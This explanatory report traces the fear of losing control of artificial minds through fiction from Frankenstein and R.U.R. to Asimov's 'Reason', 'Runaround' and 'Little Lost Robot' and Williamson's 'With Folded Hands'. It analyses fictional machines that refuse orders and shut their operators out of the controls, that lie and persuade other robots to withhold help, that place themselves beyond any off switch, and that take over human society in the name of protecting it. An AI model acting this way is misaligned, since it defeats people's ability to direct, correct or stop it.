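# The fear of losing control of artificial minds, in fiction and in public opinion since 1941

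## What "losing control" means, and the machine stories before 1941

The fear of losing control of artificial minds is the worry that people will build a thinking machine and then be unable to direct, correct or stop it. Writers explored the idea long before computers existed. Its best-known version is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). About a century later, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek popularized the word "robot", and by the 1930s American pulp magazines (cheap fiction monthlies) were printing many stories about murderous machines. Pollsters began asking the public about computers only in the 1960s.

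Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and science fiction writer, thought the fear was mistaken and spent much of his career writing about robots that did not warrant it. In his story "Reason" (April 1941), a robot stops taking orders but goes on doing its job well. The story is a good starting point because it separates disobeying people from harming them, which earlier writers had mostly treated as the same thing.

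### Four ways of losing control

"Loss of control" here means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a machine that affects them. It takes four forms. In a *malfunction*, the machine behaves erratically but has no aim against anyone, as when a robot nurse with a loose part hurts the child in its care. In a *refusal*, the machine works but will not obey, or will not let anyone switch it off, like the robot in "Reason". A *revolt* is an attack on people or an attempt to rule them, as when the artificial workers in Čapek's play kill almost everybody. In a *handover*, people give their decisions to machines, without any attack, and then cannot take them back or no longer want to. This has happened to the citizens of E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), whom the literary scholar Roslynn Haynes calls "voluntary appendages of the machine" in Literary Hub's *It's Been 100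 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*.

This classification is specific to this report, not standard among critics or pollsters, and some stories fit two of the forms. It is useful because the phrase "out of control" covers so much. If a pollster asked whether machines might get out of control, someone who expects a computer to lose his bank records and someone who expects computers to exterminate mankind could both say yes, though their fears are very different.

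A related worry, that the wrong person controls the machine, falls outside all four forms. In the Italian film *L'uomo meccanico* (1921), which Haynes describes, a criminal gang takes over a scientist's remote-controlled robot and uses it for robberies and similar crimes. In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), the inventor Rotwang makes a robot double of a young woman to destroy the city's workers.

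### The stock of stories in 1940

The golem is the oldest figure that a magazine reader of 1940 was likely to have met. It is a servant made of mud, named after the Hebrew word for a shapeless mass. In the most famous version, which the Wordorigins entry *robot / android* retells, the sixteenth-century rabbi Judah Loew ben Bezalel makes one to defend the Prague ghetto from a pogrom. As people usually tell the legend, the golem then runs amok because it malfunctions, not because it has a quarrel with the people it was supposed to protect.

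Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is harder to place. An apprentice enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out, doesn't know how to stop it, and floods the house before the sorcerer comes home. Walt Disney put the tale on the screen in *Fantasia* in 1940, so it was fresh in people's minds. The broom does exactly what the apprentice told it to do, but too much of it. Refusal is probably the best label, since the broom will not stop, although it has no will of its own. An essay on machines in fiction on Aberystwyth University's website groups the broom with the golem because neither has a mind of its own and somebody regains control in both tales.

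Shelley's creature does have a mind. Victor Frankenstein assembles it and abandons it, and it takes revenge by killing the people closest to him. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster* entry, the creature starts life gentle and turns monstrous because its maker and everyone else reject it in horror. Common speech leaves out this grievance, and a "Frankenstein monster" now means just a thing that turns on its maker. Shelley also raised the larger danger that later writers would prefer. Her Frankenstein agrees to make the creature a mate but tears up the half-finished body, partly because he fears the pair would breed and threaten mankind.

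That threat comes true in Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, short for "Rossum's Universal Robots", which opened in Prague in 1921. The robots are made of something like living tissue rather than metal, and a factory mass-produces them and sells them as labour. Old Rossum, an inventor, discovers the substance by accident while trying to prove that God is unnecessary. A younger Rossum sees a business in it and removes everything a worker does not need, including feelings. Domin, the factory's manager, looks forward to a world in which nobody has to work. The robots rise against their masters and, in Haynes's account, spare one human being on condition that he rediscover the lost formula for making more of them.

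The word *robot* comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Karel Čapek, who is usually credited with it, gave the credit to his brother Josef, a painter, in a December 1933 newspaper column that Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) reproduces. According to Glagoslav's *Who Invented the Word Robot*, Karel had thought of *labori*, from the Latin for labour, but disliked it, and Josef, at his easel with a brush in his mouth, told him to use *robots* instead.

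*R.U.R.* is plainly a story of revolt, but it has an element of handover, because Domin's customers have let the robots do everything and can do little for themselves by the time the killing starts. Čapek had the recent war in mind as much as any future one. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* explains that Čapek was appalled by the war's mechanical and chemical weapons. After the premiere, he told a London paper that the "product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", a concise definition of loss of control that he meant to cover things that already existed.

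Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (*Weird Tales*, December 1926) is a pulp version of this theme. Detmold, a professor of electrochemistry, builds an artificial brain, an egg of black metal about ten inches long, and loses his post over it. At this stage he has full control of the brain, because the current that makes it conscious comes through wires from apparatus across the room, and he switches it off after each demonstration. When his only friend, Lanier, asks what an intelligence that was "a brain without a soul" might be like, Detmold calls the question theology and carries on with his work.

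Hamilton is unusually careful in showing how control is lost. Over three years of solitary work, Detmold gives the brain eyes, an ear and two flexible arms, then finds a way to produce the current inside the brain itself, so that it needs nothing from outside. He records this as his great success and doesn't notice that he has given up his means of switching it off. He teaches the brain to read, and it takes in science but rejects all fiction and poetry. He cannot get it to answer a written message. He then falls ill, and when he returns from more than a month in a Pittsburgh hospital, the brain has gone. He finds it in the hills, floating a few inches off the ground and directing machines it has built for itself. It sprays him with a gas that dissolves the bones of two of his fingers, and he stumbles home with a single word in his head, "Frankenstein".

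The brain then builds twenty or more walking giants, each a hundred yards high, which wreck the town of Stockton and gas its people. Hamilton adds one more idea about control here. The brain gives its giants some intelligence of their own but, to avoid repeating its maker's mistake, keeps them too weak to revolt and almost wholly dependent on its commands. Detmold takes command of the brain's abandoned machines, builds an enormous wheel with them, and attacks the brain in it. A giant plucks him from the hub and throws him to his death, but the unsteered wheel topples onto the brain and crushes it. All the other giants drop at once. Mankind is saved because the brain controlled its servants better than its maker had controlled it, and had left itself as the single point of failure.

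### Asimov's objection, and "Robbie"

Asimov grew up on stories of this sort and got sick of them. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), quoted on a University of Michigan page, he complained of a "dull hundred-times-told tale" in which men create robots and the robots destroy their creator. He blamed the influence of *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* He also resented the "purely faustian interpretation of science", in which anyone who finds out too much must be punished for it.

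His counter-argument came from engineering. In a 1981 passage that the Aberystwyth University essay reproduces, he wrote that people have always met the dangers of a tool with another tool, answering smoke with the chimney and the spear with the shield. He argued that a robot would be a product like any other, and its makers would build in safety features. He conceded that the fear had some basis, writing in the same place, "As the human control decreases, the machine becomes frightening in exact proportion". But he thought it was a mistake and called it the "Frankenstein complex", a term that, according to SF Encyclopedia, he first used in the story "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947). He defined it elsewhere as ["the unreasoning human fear of robots"]. Anyone who accepts the term has already agreed that the fear is unreasonable, which is the point in dispute.

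Asimov's "hundred times" is a memory of his teenage reading, written down decades later, not a count. SF Encyclopedia calls his pose as a pioneer "a trifle disingenuous", since several writers had published friendly robots before him. The most important was Eando Binder, whose "I, Robot" appeared in the January 1939 issue of *Amazing Stories*. An accident kills the scientist who built the robot Adam Link, people blame the robot, and armed men hunt it. It finds a copy of *Frankenstein*, understands what they are afraid of, gives up any thought of revenge and prepares to destroy itself. So the idea that the fear might be the humans' problem was already in print. Asimov later acknowledged this in *The Complete Robot* (1982), where he divided the robot stories of his youth into Robot-as-Menace and a much smaller class, Robot-as-Pathos, and named Binder's story as one of two that had particularly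 impressed him. He began writing a Robot-as-Pathos story of his own on 10 June 1939.

The result was "Robbie", which *Super Science Stories* printed in September 1940 under the title "Strange Playfellow". Robbie is a robot nursemaid who cannot speak. Gloria Weston, the little girl he looks after, prefers him to other children, and her mother wants him out of the house. RealClearBooks' *What Isaac Asimov Reveals About Living with A.I* quotes the mother's objection, "I won't have my daughter entrusted to a machine". She adds that it has no soul. She worries that Gloria will never learn to get on with people, and that Robbie may go wrong and hurt the girl. In the terms above, the second worry is a fear of malfunction, not of an uprising.

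Mr. Weston gives in to his wife and sends Robbie back to the factory. Gloria pines for Robbie, and a collie does not console her. Mr. Weston then arranges a factory tour so that she will come across Robbie at work. She runs in front of a moving vehicle to reach him, Robbie saves her life, and Mrs. Weston relents. Robbie does nothing wrong in the story. The only machine that fails is a room-sized "Talking Robot" in a museum, which breaks down because Gloria asks it a question it cannot process.

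The remark about the soul shows what Asimov changed. Čapek's Domin says that his robots have no soul as a description of his product. Lanier says it in "The Metal Giants" as a warning, and events prove him right. Mrs. Weston says the same thing, but Asimov makes her wrong. Mr. Weston assures her that Robbie cannot help being kind, because "He's a machine—made so", and since Asimov makes this true in the story, her fear can only be a prejudice. In the book version, in *I, Robot* (1950), he extended the prejudice beyond one household, and the robot expert Susan Calvin remembers people who called her company "blasphemers and demon-creators".

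He also added the First Law of Robotics to the 1950 text; it does not appear in the magazine version. Asimov imagined the Three Laws of Robotics as safety features in his robots' "positronic" brains, the fictional devices that give them minds. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. By Asimov's account, he first set them out in full in "Runaround" (1942), so readers of "Robbie" in 1940 and "Reason" in 1941 did not have this list.

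Haynes reads the laws as a device to prevent the kind of takeover that Čapek had staged, and they do explicitly rule out revolt. They offer less protection against the other forms of losing control. A robot must refuse a harmful order, and because it may not stand by while people come to harm, it has a reason to start making their decisions for them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A story is evidence of what a writer could imagine and an editor would buy. The editor's choice matters more than it may seem. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, rejected "Robbie" in 1939, and it was published because Frederik Pohl, who had briefly been Asimov's agent, became an editor and bought it. Stories also need trouble. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) offers this as one possible reason why tales of rebellious machines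 are memorable, and suggests that they may excite people about the technology more than they warn them off it. The number of robot revolts in fiction therefore can't show how many readers were afraid of robots. Fear in a plot isn't enough evidence either, since it appears in both *R.U.R.* and "Robbie", whose writers took opposite views of it.

Scientists' and officials' accounts of how a story affected them are useful, but they rely on memories that are often decades old, and people like their memories to form a coherent story. A count of newspaper articles shows what journalists published on a theme, as the researcher defined it, in the papers and years she chose, but not whether anyone read the articles.

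Surveys are the most direct evidence of public opinion, but they record answers to a particular wording on a particular date. To show that a fear has grown or faded, a pollster needs a trend question, one put in the same words to comparable samples at different times. Without one, a difference between a figure from the 1960s and a figure from the 2020s may come only from a change in the question. Even a good trend doesn't show why opinion changed, since films, newspapers and the machines themselves were all changing over the same years. Experiments can test causes. A researcher randomly chooses who sees a film or reads a story and who does not, so that a later difference between the groups can count as its effect. But while an experiment can test one film on a few hundred people for an afternoon, it can't measure how growing up with *Frankenstein* affects a whole country.

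## Asimov's "Reason": a robot that stops obeying and does its job well

Asimov wrote "Reason" in October and November 1940, soon after "Robbie" appeared in print. Campbell had rejected "Robbie", but he bought the new story on 22 November and printed it in April 1941. It was the third story he took from Asimov and the first he accepted without asking for a revision. Asimov later wrote that he had little ambition for his robot stories at the time beyond selling them to the magazines, so critics' claims of a grand design in this one call for some caution.

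The story takes place on Solar Station #5, which is a mile across and beams energy from the Sun to Earth and other planets. Men used to run these stations without robots. The heat, radiation and electron storms made it a hard post, so robots took over the labour and only two human executives stayed at each station. In this story they are the fairly patient Gregory Powell and the impatient Michael Donovan. They have to find out whether a new robot, QT-1, which they call Cutie, can do their job too. If it can, people will only need to go there to bring spare parts.

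### The argument for the Master

Powell tells Cutie that he and Donovan assembled it a week ago, which Cutie finds improbable. Powell opens a shutter and shows Cutie the stars. He explains that the dots are distant globes, that the station beams energy to a few of them, and that billions of people live on the bright one in the corner. Cutie calls this an implausible hypothesis and leaves to work things out for itself.

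After two days of thinking, Cutie has an argument. It starts where Descartes did, with the fact that it thinks and therefore exists, and asks what caused it to exist. It notes that human beings are soft, get their energy by burning food inefficiently, fall unconscious at regular intervals and work worse whenever the temperature or air pressure changes. Cutie has a strong metal body, runs on electricity with almost no waste and never sleeps. It takes as self-evident that no being can create one superior to itself, so it concludes that the men did not make it. Cutie reasons that its creator must be more powerful than it is, and settles on the energy converter, which everybody on the station serves and which it calls the Master. It believes the Master made humans first because they were easiest, then ordinary robots, and finally Cutie, to replace the last humans.

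Cutie's conclusion that the men did not make it follows from its premises, but the argument depends almost entirely on the rule about superior beings, which nothing supports. Without that rule, human weaknesses are not evidence of who built whom. Cutie's inference that the converter made it is weaker still, because everyone's attention to a machine doesn't show that the machine can create anything. Cutie is also less strict than it claims to be. It tells the men that it accepts nothing on authority, but when Donovan asks what the beams are for, it replies that the Master has his own purposes and that it seeks only to serve.

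Cutie has an answer to all the evidence the men produce. The robot says that planets look like disks through the telescope because the instrument magnifies them to help with aiming, and that the extra stars it reveals are optical illusions. Cutie has read all the books in the library and says the Master supplied them because humans can't reason and need some explanation of their existence.

Donovan then suggests building another robot before Cutie's eyes. The men assemble a simple MC model, fit its brain into its skull and throw a switch. The new robot climbs clumsily off the table and asks for work. Cutie still doesn't believe them. It says they have only put together existing parts, which the Master made.

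Cutie is right that assembling a robot is not the same as creating one. The demonstration would also have failed even if Powell and Donovan had made every part themselves, though nobody in the story mentions this. Cutie's rule is that no being can make its own superior, and a simple MC model is hardly superior to the two men.

### The takeover

At first the men laugh. Powell orders Cutie to forget the Master, threatens to dismantle it, and hands it some graphs to file. Cutie takes them away without a word. Donovan then finds the twenty other robots in the engine room, kneeling before the machinery they are supposed to service. Cutie has converted them. They chant that "There is no Master but the Master" and that QT-1 is his prophet, copying the Muslim profession of faith.

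Donovan orders the robots back to work, but none of them obeys. He curses the Master and spits on the machine. Cutie whispers that this is sacrilege and bars both men from the control room and the engine room, and two robots carry Donovan upstairs. Later, with an arm around Powell's shoulder, Cutie kindly explains that it now tends the Master in the men's place, so they have lost their reason for existing. It says it feels a sort of affection for them and will give them food, clothing and shelter for the short time they probably have left. "He's pensioning us off, Greg!" Donovan yells, humiliated.

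The robots refuse orders without injuring anyone or showing any wish to, though they do pin Donovan's arms, and a guard shoves him back when he runs for the door. The threats come from the men. Donovan threatens to knock Cutie's head off, take Cutie apart, coagulate the other robots' brains with alternating current and pour nitric acid into Cutie's joints. Cutie can't be planning to conquer mankind, because it doesn't believe that mankind exists beyond the two men on board.

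### The storm

An electron storm is heading across the beam to Earth, and Powell is certain that the beam will go out of focus with only Cutie at the controls. A drift of a hundredth of a millisecond of arc is enough to burn hundreds of square miles of Earth. After the storm, Cutie brings Powell the day's readings, which show that it held the beam on the receiving station to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond of arc, one hundredth of the drift that would have caused the disaster.

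A hundredth of a millisecond of arc is one 360-millionth of a degree. Asimov doesn't give the station's distance from Earth, but if it is about as far away as the Sun, a drift of that size would move the beam's aim by roughly 24 feet. Cutie's error would come to less than three inches. A 24-foot shift in aim couldn't by itself burn hundreds of square miles, so the damage has to come from the beam losing its focus, as the narrator indicates without explaining how such a small drift would cause that. For the plot, it matters only that Cutie's error was a small fraction of the dangerous drift, too small for its success to be a lucky near miss. Powell has never seen anyone handle an electron storm so well.

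Cutie doesn't know it has done this. "Focus? What's that?" it asks when Powell congratulates it. It has kept the dials at equilibrium because that is the Master's will, and it leaves in annoyance because the men have started talking about Earth again.

### Powell's two explanations, and the two texts

On the night before the storm, Powell gives Donovan his explanation of Cutie's beliefs. "You can prove anything you want by coldly logical reason", he says, if you choose the right postulates, the assumptions that an argument starts from and doesn't prove. He and Donovan have theirs and Cutie has its own. Powell says that people hold postulates by faith and that nothing can shake them. This explains why arguing with Cutie is useless, but not why a robot with such odd postulates runs the station perfectly.

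His second explanation deals with that, but it relies on the Three Laws, and the magazine text in *Astounding Science-Fiction* (1941) doesn't contain it. Asimov added it for the 1950 book *I, Robot*, where he placed "Runaround", the story that introduces the Laws, directly before "Reason" and joined the two with a new opening paragraph. Readers of the book therefore meet Cutie just after learning that robots must obey human orders, and a robot that won't obey needs explaining. The main changes were these:

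| Passage | April 1941 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Why a new robot ought to be safe | Its brain has no paths that could lead to anger or hate | The Three Laws hold |
| Donovan's complaint when the robots confine him | The robots "are guaranteed to be subordinate" | Obedience is the Second Law |
| Powell's objection to attacking Cutie with acid | Cutie won't let them get near it, and the other robots might take the men apart | Cutie won't let them get near it |
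| Why Cutie shut the men out | Only its own religious reasons | The First Law, according to Powell |
| Population of Earth | Five billion | Three billion |

The magazine version is slightly more frightening. In it, Powell thinks the newly religious robots might kill two men for attacking their prophet, which Asimov had to cut because the First Law makes it impossible. The earlier safeguard is also weaker, because a robot that can't hate people may still ignore them. Cutie therefore breaks no rule in 1941 except the makers' guarantee. Powell jokes that the robots are still subordinate, but to the Master.

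In the 1950 text, Powell calls it inevitable that Cutie would keep the men away from the controls, whatever they ordered. He reasons that obedience is only the Second Law, while preventing harm to humans is the First. On this station, preventing harm means keeping the beam steady, and Cutie is sure that it can do this better than the men because it considers itself the superior being.

Powell's theory is that concern for people on Earth moves Cutie, but Cutie doesn't believe that there are any people on Earth. Powell accounts for this with the phrase "whether he knows it or not", which requires some part of Cutie's brain to know that Earth is real and act on that knowledge while the rest denies it. Asimov could have meant this, and it would fit with the graphs Powell gave Cutie to file, which contained his data on the coming storm. But Cutie took over straight after Donovan spat on the machine,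 and the reasons it gave were sacrilege and the men's lost function. Powell thinks of the theory when he is exhausted and relieved, just before he falls asleep, and nobody in the story tests it.

The theory also looks much like Cutie's own reasoning. *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a UNC Charlotte course page, treats Cutie as the rationalist, who deduces truths from assumptions it won't question, and the two men as empiricists, who go by observation. A footnote adds that across the whole of *I, Robot* one could call Powell and Donovan the rationalists, since they work out what is wrong with a robot by starting from the Three Laws. In the speech Asimov added in 1950, for example, Powell assumes that the Laws hold and looks for an explanation of Cutie's behaviour that leaves them intact, much as Cutie explains the telescope and the library in ways that preserve its belief in the Master.

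### "What's the difference what he believes!"

Donovan is still uneasy after the storm and asks how they can trust Cutie with the station if it doesn't believe in Earth. Powell asks him whether Cutie can handle the station. Donovan admits that it can, and Powell answers, "Then what's the difference what he believes!" Powell has a decent argument, since Cutie follows dials, instruments and graphs, which is all the men ever did.

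The argument holds only while keeping the dials level also keeps Earth safe. If an instrument developed a fault and its needle stayed level while the beam burned a city, Powell would at first do no better than Cutie, because he would be reading the same needle. But once a message arrived from Earth, Powell would stop trusting the needle and would move the beam or cut it off, because he cares about the needle only for the sake of the people there. Cutie thinks keeping the needle level is the whole job, so it would dismiss the message as more of the men's talk about an imaginary planet and hold the beam in place. Its accuracy, which saved Earth in the storm, would now do harm, because a less precise operator might let the beam drift off the city.

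Powell and Donovan can't regain control of the station. They can't enter the control room, the other robots take Cutie's orders, and the men have already tried every argument they could think of. After the storm they have no more control than before, and only their feelings about it have changed.

Whether the First Law in the 1950 text would save the city depends on how the Law works. If it works through what Cutie believes, it wouldn't, because Cutie believes there is nobody there to save. If it works through some hidden knowledge of Earth, it might, but then the hidden part of the brain would have to accept a message that Cutie's reasoning rejects. Powell's explanation doesn't settle which is right, and he doesn't need to settle it because the dials are working properly.

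Cutie has passed one test, and Powell is already planning to expand the scheme. He suggests bringing new QT models to the station one at a time, each with an automatic switch that turns it off within the week, after it has had time to learn the cult of the Master from Cutie, its prophet. The company could then move the robot to another station and restart it. The robots would finally have an off switch, but Powell wants it for moving converts between stations and doesn't mention using one on Cutie. Every station would have an operator with the same false belief, so an error that the belief hid on one station could go unnoticed on all of them.

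By this point Powell can't take the controls back from the robot, and he no longer wants to. He doesn't tell his replacement, Franz Muller, a stiff Prussian who arrives announcing that he won't let the new robot touch the controls unless it is good. Powell replies that it is pretty good and that Muller won't have to bother much with the controls, then boards the ship grinning. He is playing a practical joke on a pompous colleague, but it means that Muller takes charge of the station without knowing that the robot controls it.

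### Warning, satire or joke

That ending supports readers who take "Reason" as a warning. The LitCharts study guide to Asimov's *I, Robot* calls it the first of several stories in the book which hint that people will lose control of robots as the robots advance, and links Cutie's disobedience to its unusual intelligence. Intelligence is only part of the explanation, and if the story is a warning, it is about persuasion at least as much. Only an advanced robot could have invented the Master, but the twenty ordinary robots also stop obeying, simply because Cutie preaches to them. Even Donovan wavers after the failed demonstration, asking Powell in a hushed voice whether Cutie might be right, because it sounds so confident.

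*Asimov's "Reason"* (1997) offers a more political reading. It presents Cutie as a rebel against an oppressive order, which it compares to the American South before the Civil War. The men do treat Cutie badly. They give it a belittling nickname, laugh at its questions and threaten to take it apart. But Cutie never objects to servitude. It wants to serve, more devoutly than the men ever did, and it sets up its own hierarchy with humans near the bottom. The essay concedes that the established system prevails, since Cutie goes on doing the job people built it for.

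Powell states the satire of reason outright in his speech about postulates. The religious satire is just as plain, and the makers of the British television series *Out of the Unknown* saw it too, calling their 1967 adaptation "The Prophet". The episode is lost, apart from some sound extracts and photographs. UNC Charlotte warns against calling the story simply anti-religious, and I agree to the extent that the cult does no damage, the believers work well, and Powell himself says his side rests on faith too.

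For the readers of April 1941, though, the story was mainly a comedy. Its heading in *Astounding Science-Fiction* described a robot that reasons its way from facts to a "wacky" conclusion, and much of the humor is at the expense of the Frankenstein story. When the men build the MC model, the scene has a body on a table, a switch, a jolt of electricity and twitching limbs, and then the creature sits up and says, "I would like to start work. Where must I go?" Cutie does turn on its makers, but by pitying them. Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" begins on the next page of the issue. Its biochemist breeds a race of tiny intelligent creatures and torments them with floods and heat until they invent things for him, whereas Powell and Donovan can't even get Cutie to admit that they made it.

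Asimov expected the public of the future to be wary of robots. In the magazine text, the men have to assemble robots on the station because an interplanetary law forbids intelligent robots on any inhabited planet. The narrator calls this law "sociologically necessary". In the 1950 text, the narrator mentions strict laws against robots on Earth. Cutie could not legally go to Earth in either version, even though it can run the station that supplies the planet with energy.

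## Printed stories from 1942 to 1967

Cutie stops taking orders, but nobody gets hurt. Over the next few years, several writers wrote about the opposite case, in which a machine follows its orders, or tries to, and people suffer as a result. The first four stories below all appeared in *Astounding*, so they reflect what one editor, Campbell, was willing to buy. Some are gloomier than his reputation suggests. In McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), Williamson, who wrote for Campbell for years, remembers him as strongly committed to fiction with a positive attitude toward technology.

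| Work | The machine's orders | Form of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov, "Runaround" (1942) | Fetch some selenium | Malfunction |
| Isaac Asimov, "Little Lost Robot" (1947) | "Go lose yourself" | Refusal, close to revolt at the end |
| Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Serve and obey people, and guard them from harm | Handover, backed by force |
| Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Run the world economy for human good | Handover |
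| Stanisław Lem, *The Investigation* (1959) | Out-plan the enemy | Handover |
| Harlan Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Run a world war | Revolt |

### A robot running in circles

In "Runaround", Powell and Donovan have been on Mercury for twelve hours and are already in danger of roasting. The photocell banks that protect their station from the sun are failing, and the men need selenium to repair them. Their suits can protect them for only twenty minutes in direct sunlight, so Donovan sends a robot, SPD-13 or "Speedy", to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it hasn't come back. Donovan has tracked it by radio, and the dots on his map form a rough circle around the pool.

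Powell works out why by reciting the Three Laws. Asimov describes them here more as forces of varying strength inside the robot's brain than as commandments. Donovan's order pulls Speedy toward the pool through the Second Law. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, so the Third Law, self-preservation, pushes Speedy away. The pull is equally strong everywhere, but the push grows as Speedy gets nearer. Speedy therefore advances when far from the pool, retreats when close to it, and ends up at the distance where the push equals the pull.

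For an ordinary robot with a firm order, P would be greater than D even at the edge of the pool, so the robot would collect the selenium. But Speedy is a very expensive model, so its makers strengthened the Third Law, which raises D everywhere. Donovan also gave the order casually, as a routine errand, which made P small. As a result, P and D balance well away from the pool.

The balance determines how far Speedy is from the pool but not on which side, so the robot could be anywhere on a circle around it. Asimov doesn't really explain why Speedy runs around the circle instead of standing still. Powell says the conflict has put half the paths in its brain out of order, which he calls the robot equivalent of being drunk. Speedy recites Gilbert and Sullivan at the two men and thinks they have come to play a game.

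Speedy would no longer respond to a firmer order, so the men try to increase the push instead. They throw jars of oxalic acid behind it, and the acid breaks down in the heat and gives off more carbon monoxide. Speedy backs away from the gas and toward them, but stops at the new point of balance. As the gas drifts off, it returns to its old circle. Powell realizes that changing either force will only change the size of the circle. He walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back by himself, and calls for help. The First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy recovers and carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in about 42 minutes.

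Speedy malfunctions even though no part of him has broken. Each law works as its designers intended, and the fault lies in the strengths they chose and in Donovan's tone of voice. The two men would have died within days without the selenium, but Donovan had never mentioned this, so the First Law didn't make Speedy help them until Powell put himself in danger where the robot could see him. This counts against Powell's later theory that the First Law guides Cutie, a robot that doesn't believe the people it is protecting exist. In the book, Powell proposes that theory only about half a year after his walk in the sun.

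### A robot that hides

In "Little Lost Robot", the trouble begins with robots that are too protective. Physicists at Hyper Base, a secret military research station, sometimes have to work in weak gamma radiation, which is safe for half an hour. The station's robots keep running in to drag them out, and the stronger fields destroy the robots' brains. When the physicists argue, the robots reply that somebody might forget the time and stay for an hour. Ordering the robots to keep away is useless because the First Law outranks any order. The government therefore has the manufacturer build a few robots with only half of the First Law, which may not harm a human being but may let one come to harm.

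One of them, Nestor 10, annoys a young physicist named Gerald Black on a bad morning. Black tells it to go lose itself and adds insults that he is later too embarrassed to repeat. Nestor 10 obeys by hiding among sixty-two new robots that look exactly like it, and all sixty-three deny having worked at the base. The company's mathematician, Peter Bogert, points out that nobody can cancel the order, because Black had the most authority over the robot and spoke as forcefully as possible. Nestor 10 lies to Susan Calvin because it is still obeying Black.

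Calvin wants to destroy all sixty-three robots, but they cost $30,000 each and the company refuses, so she has to find Nestor 10. She drops a weight toward a man in a chair, with a force beam ready to knock it aside, and every robot leaps up to save him. Sixty-two of them have no choice, and Nestor 10 copies them. She repeats the test with what the robots believe are deadly cables between them and the man. She expects the ordinary robots to rush to their deaths and Nestor 10 to stay seated, but none of them moves. They tell her one robot had pointed out that a robot killed on the way to a rescue saves nobody and can't save anyone later.

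Cutie converted twenty robots to a religion. Nestor 10 uses a sensible argument about consequences to persuade normal robots to sit and watch a man apparently about to be crushed. This is more worrying, because it shows that robots can be argued out of acting on the First Law.

Calvin finally catches Nestor 10 by using what the physicists at the base have taught it. Bogert warns each robot separately that lethal gamma rays will lie between it and the person in the chair, but the radiation is really harmless infrared. Only Nestor 10 has learned to tell the difference. It sees no danger and starts forward, supposing that every robot will do the same, but it is the only one that moves. It then staggers toward Calvin, saying that no one must find it, and knocks her down before Black kills it with real gamma rays. She believes that what was left of the First Law was holding it back.

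When Asimov introduced the phrase "Frankenstein complex" here, he used it less dismissively than his later definition of it as an unreasonable fear suggests. Calvin, worried about the altered robots, tells Bogert that robots are stronger and cleverer than people and that only the First Law stops them from resenting their orders. Bogert is amused and applies the phrase to her, but he admits that her fear has "a certain justification", since it is the reason for having a First Law at all. Calvin turns out to be mostly right, and she understands the danger better than Bogert does.

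### Taking over by helping

Williamson's "With Folded Hands" came out four months later, in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Its machines are as overprotective as the first robots at Hyper Base, but nobody can alter them.

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. He finds a new shop staffed by small black robots called humanoids, whose motto, which they call the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They know his name and offer his wife a free trial. The next morning, one is waiting in his office with a form that would sign his property over to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. When he says he would rather run his own business and look after himself, the humanoid replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive.

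Williamson makes the takeover convincing by keeping it commercial. The humanoids begin it without hurting or threatening anyone. They put a large deposit in the local bank, which promptly stops lending to Underhill. The trucking company and other businesses sign themselves over because they cannot compete. Underhill, distressed, drives through a red light, and the policeman who pulls him over is a humanoid. It explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that humanoids will soon do all of it. The police will then have nothing to do, because every person will be under complete supervision.

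Sledge, the elderly lodger in the room over Underhill's garage, is the only person in town who knows what is coming. He invented the humanoids on a distant planet after a war. He didn't trust people to leave the Prime Directive alone, so he protected the central brain against all human interference, including his own. He gave up his off switch deliberately, as a safety measure, whereas Hamilton's Professor Detmold did so without noticing. Sledge and Underhill build a weapon to destroy the central brain from the garage, but it fails. The humanoids then operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up cheerful and grateful to them. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* describes such operations as removing even the memory of rebellion. Underhill, who has seen what happens to unhappy people, says that he is happy too.

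Galaxy Press, a publisher, reads the folded hands of the title as a traditional sign of submission. The text also supports a simpler reading, that Underhill folds his hands at the end because he is not allowed to do anything with them. Earlier, on the evening after he discovers the shop, he enjoys mending the screen on the kitchen door with a hammer and nails, and Williamson dwells on Sledge's huge, scarred, capable hands.

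The story falls between handover and revolt. The humanoids end up ruling people, by force when necessary, but they never turn against their instructions. Troynovant observes that Williamson's motto makes the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws. The motto lists service and obedience before protection, but in practice protection takes priority, as it does in Asimov. The First Law also forbids robots from allowing harm through inaction. Since people can come to harm in almost anything they do, a robot powerful enough to enforce that clause everywhere would have to behave much like a humanoid. Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Humanoids*, the novel Williamson expanded from the story, says such protection rules out anything "dangerous, exciting, or new".

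Three years later, Asimov treated the same possibility much more optimistically in "The Evitable Conflict". Four enormous computers, the Machines, plan the economies of the world's four regions and have abolished famine, unemployment and war. No one can check their work, because mathematicians designed one brain, used it to design a better one, and repeated the process through ten stages. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, says they have gone "beyond the possibility of detailed human control".

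Byerley is worried because the Machines have begun to make small mistakes. World Steel is producing too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is in difficulty. When his experts ask a Machine to account for the steel error, it answers that the matter "admits of no explanation". Byerley discovers that the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society, dismiss its members from important posts and make applicants for those posts swear they don't belong to it.

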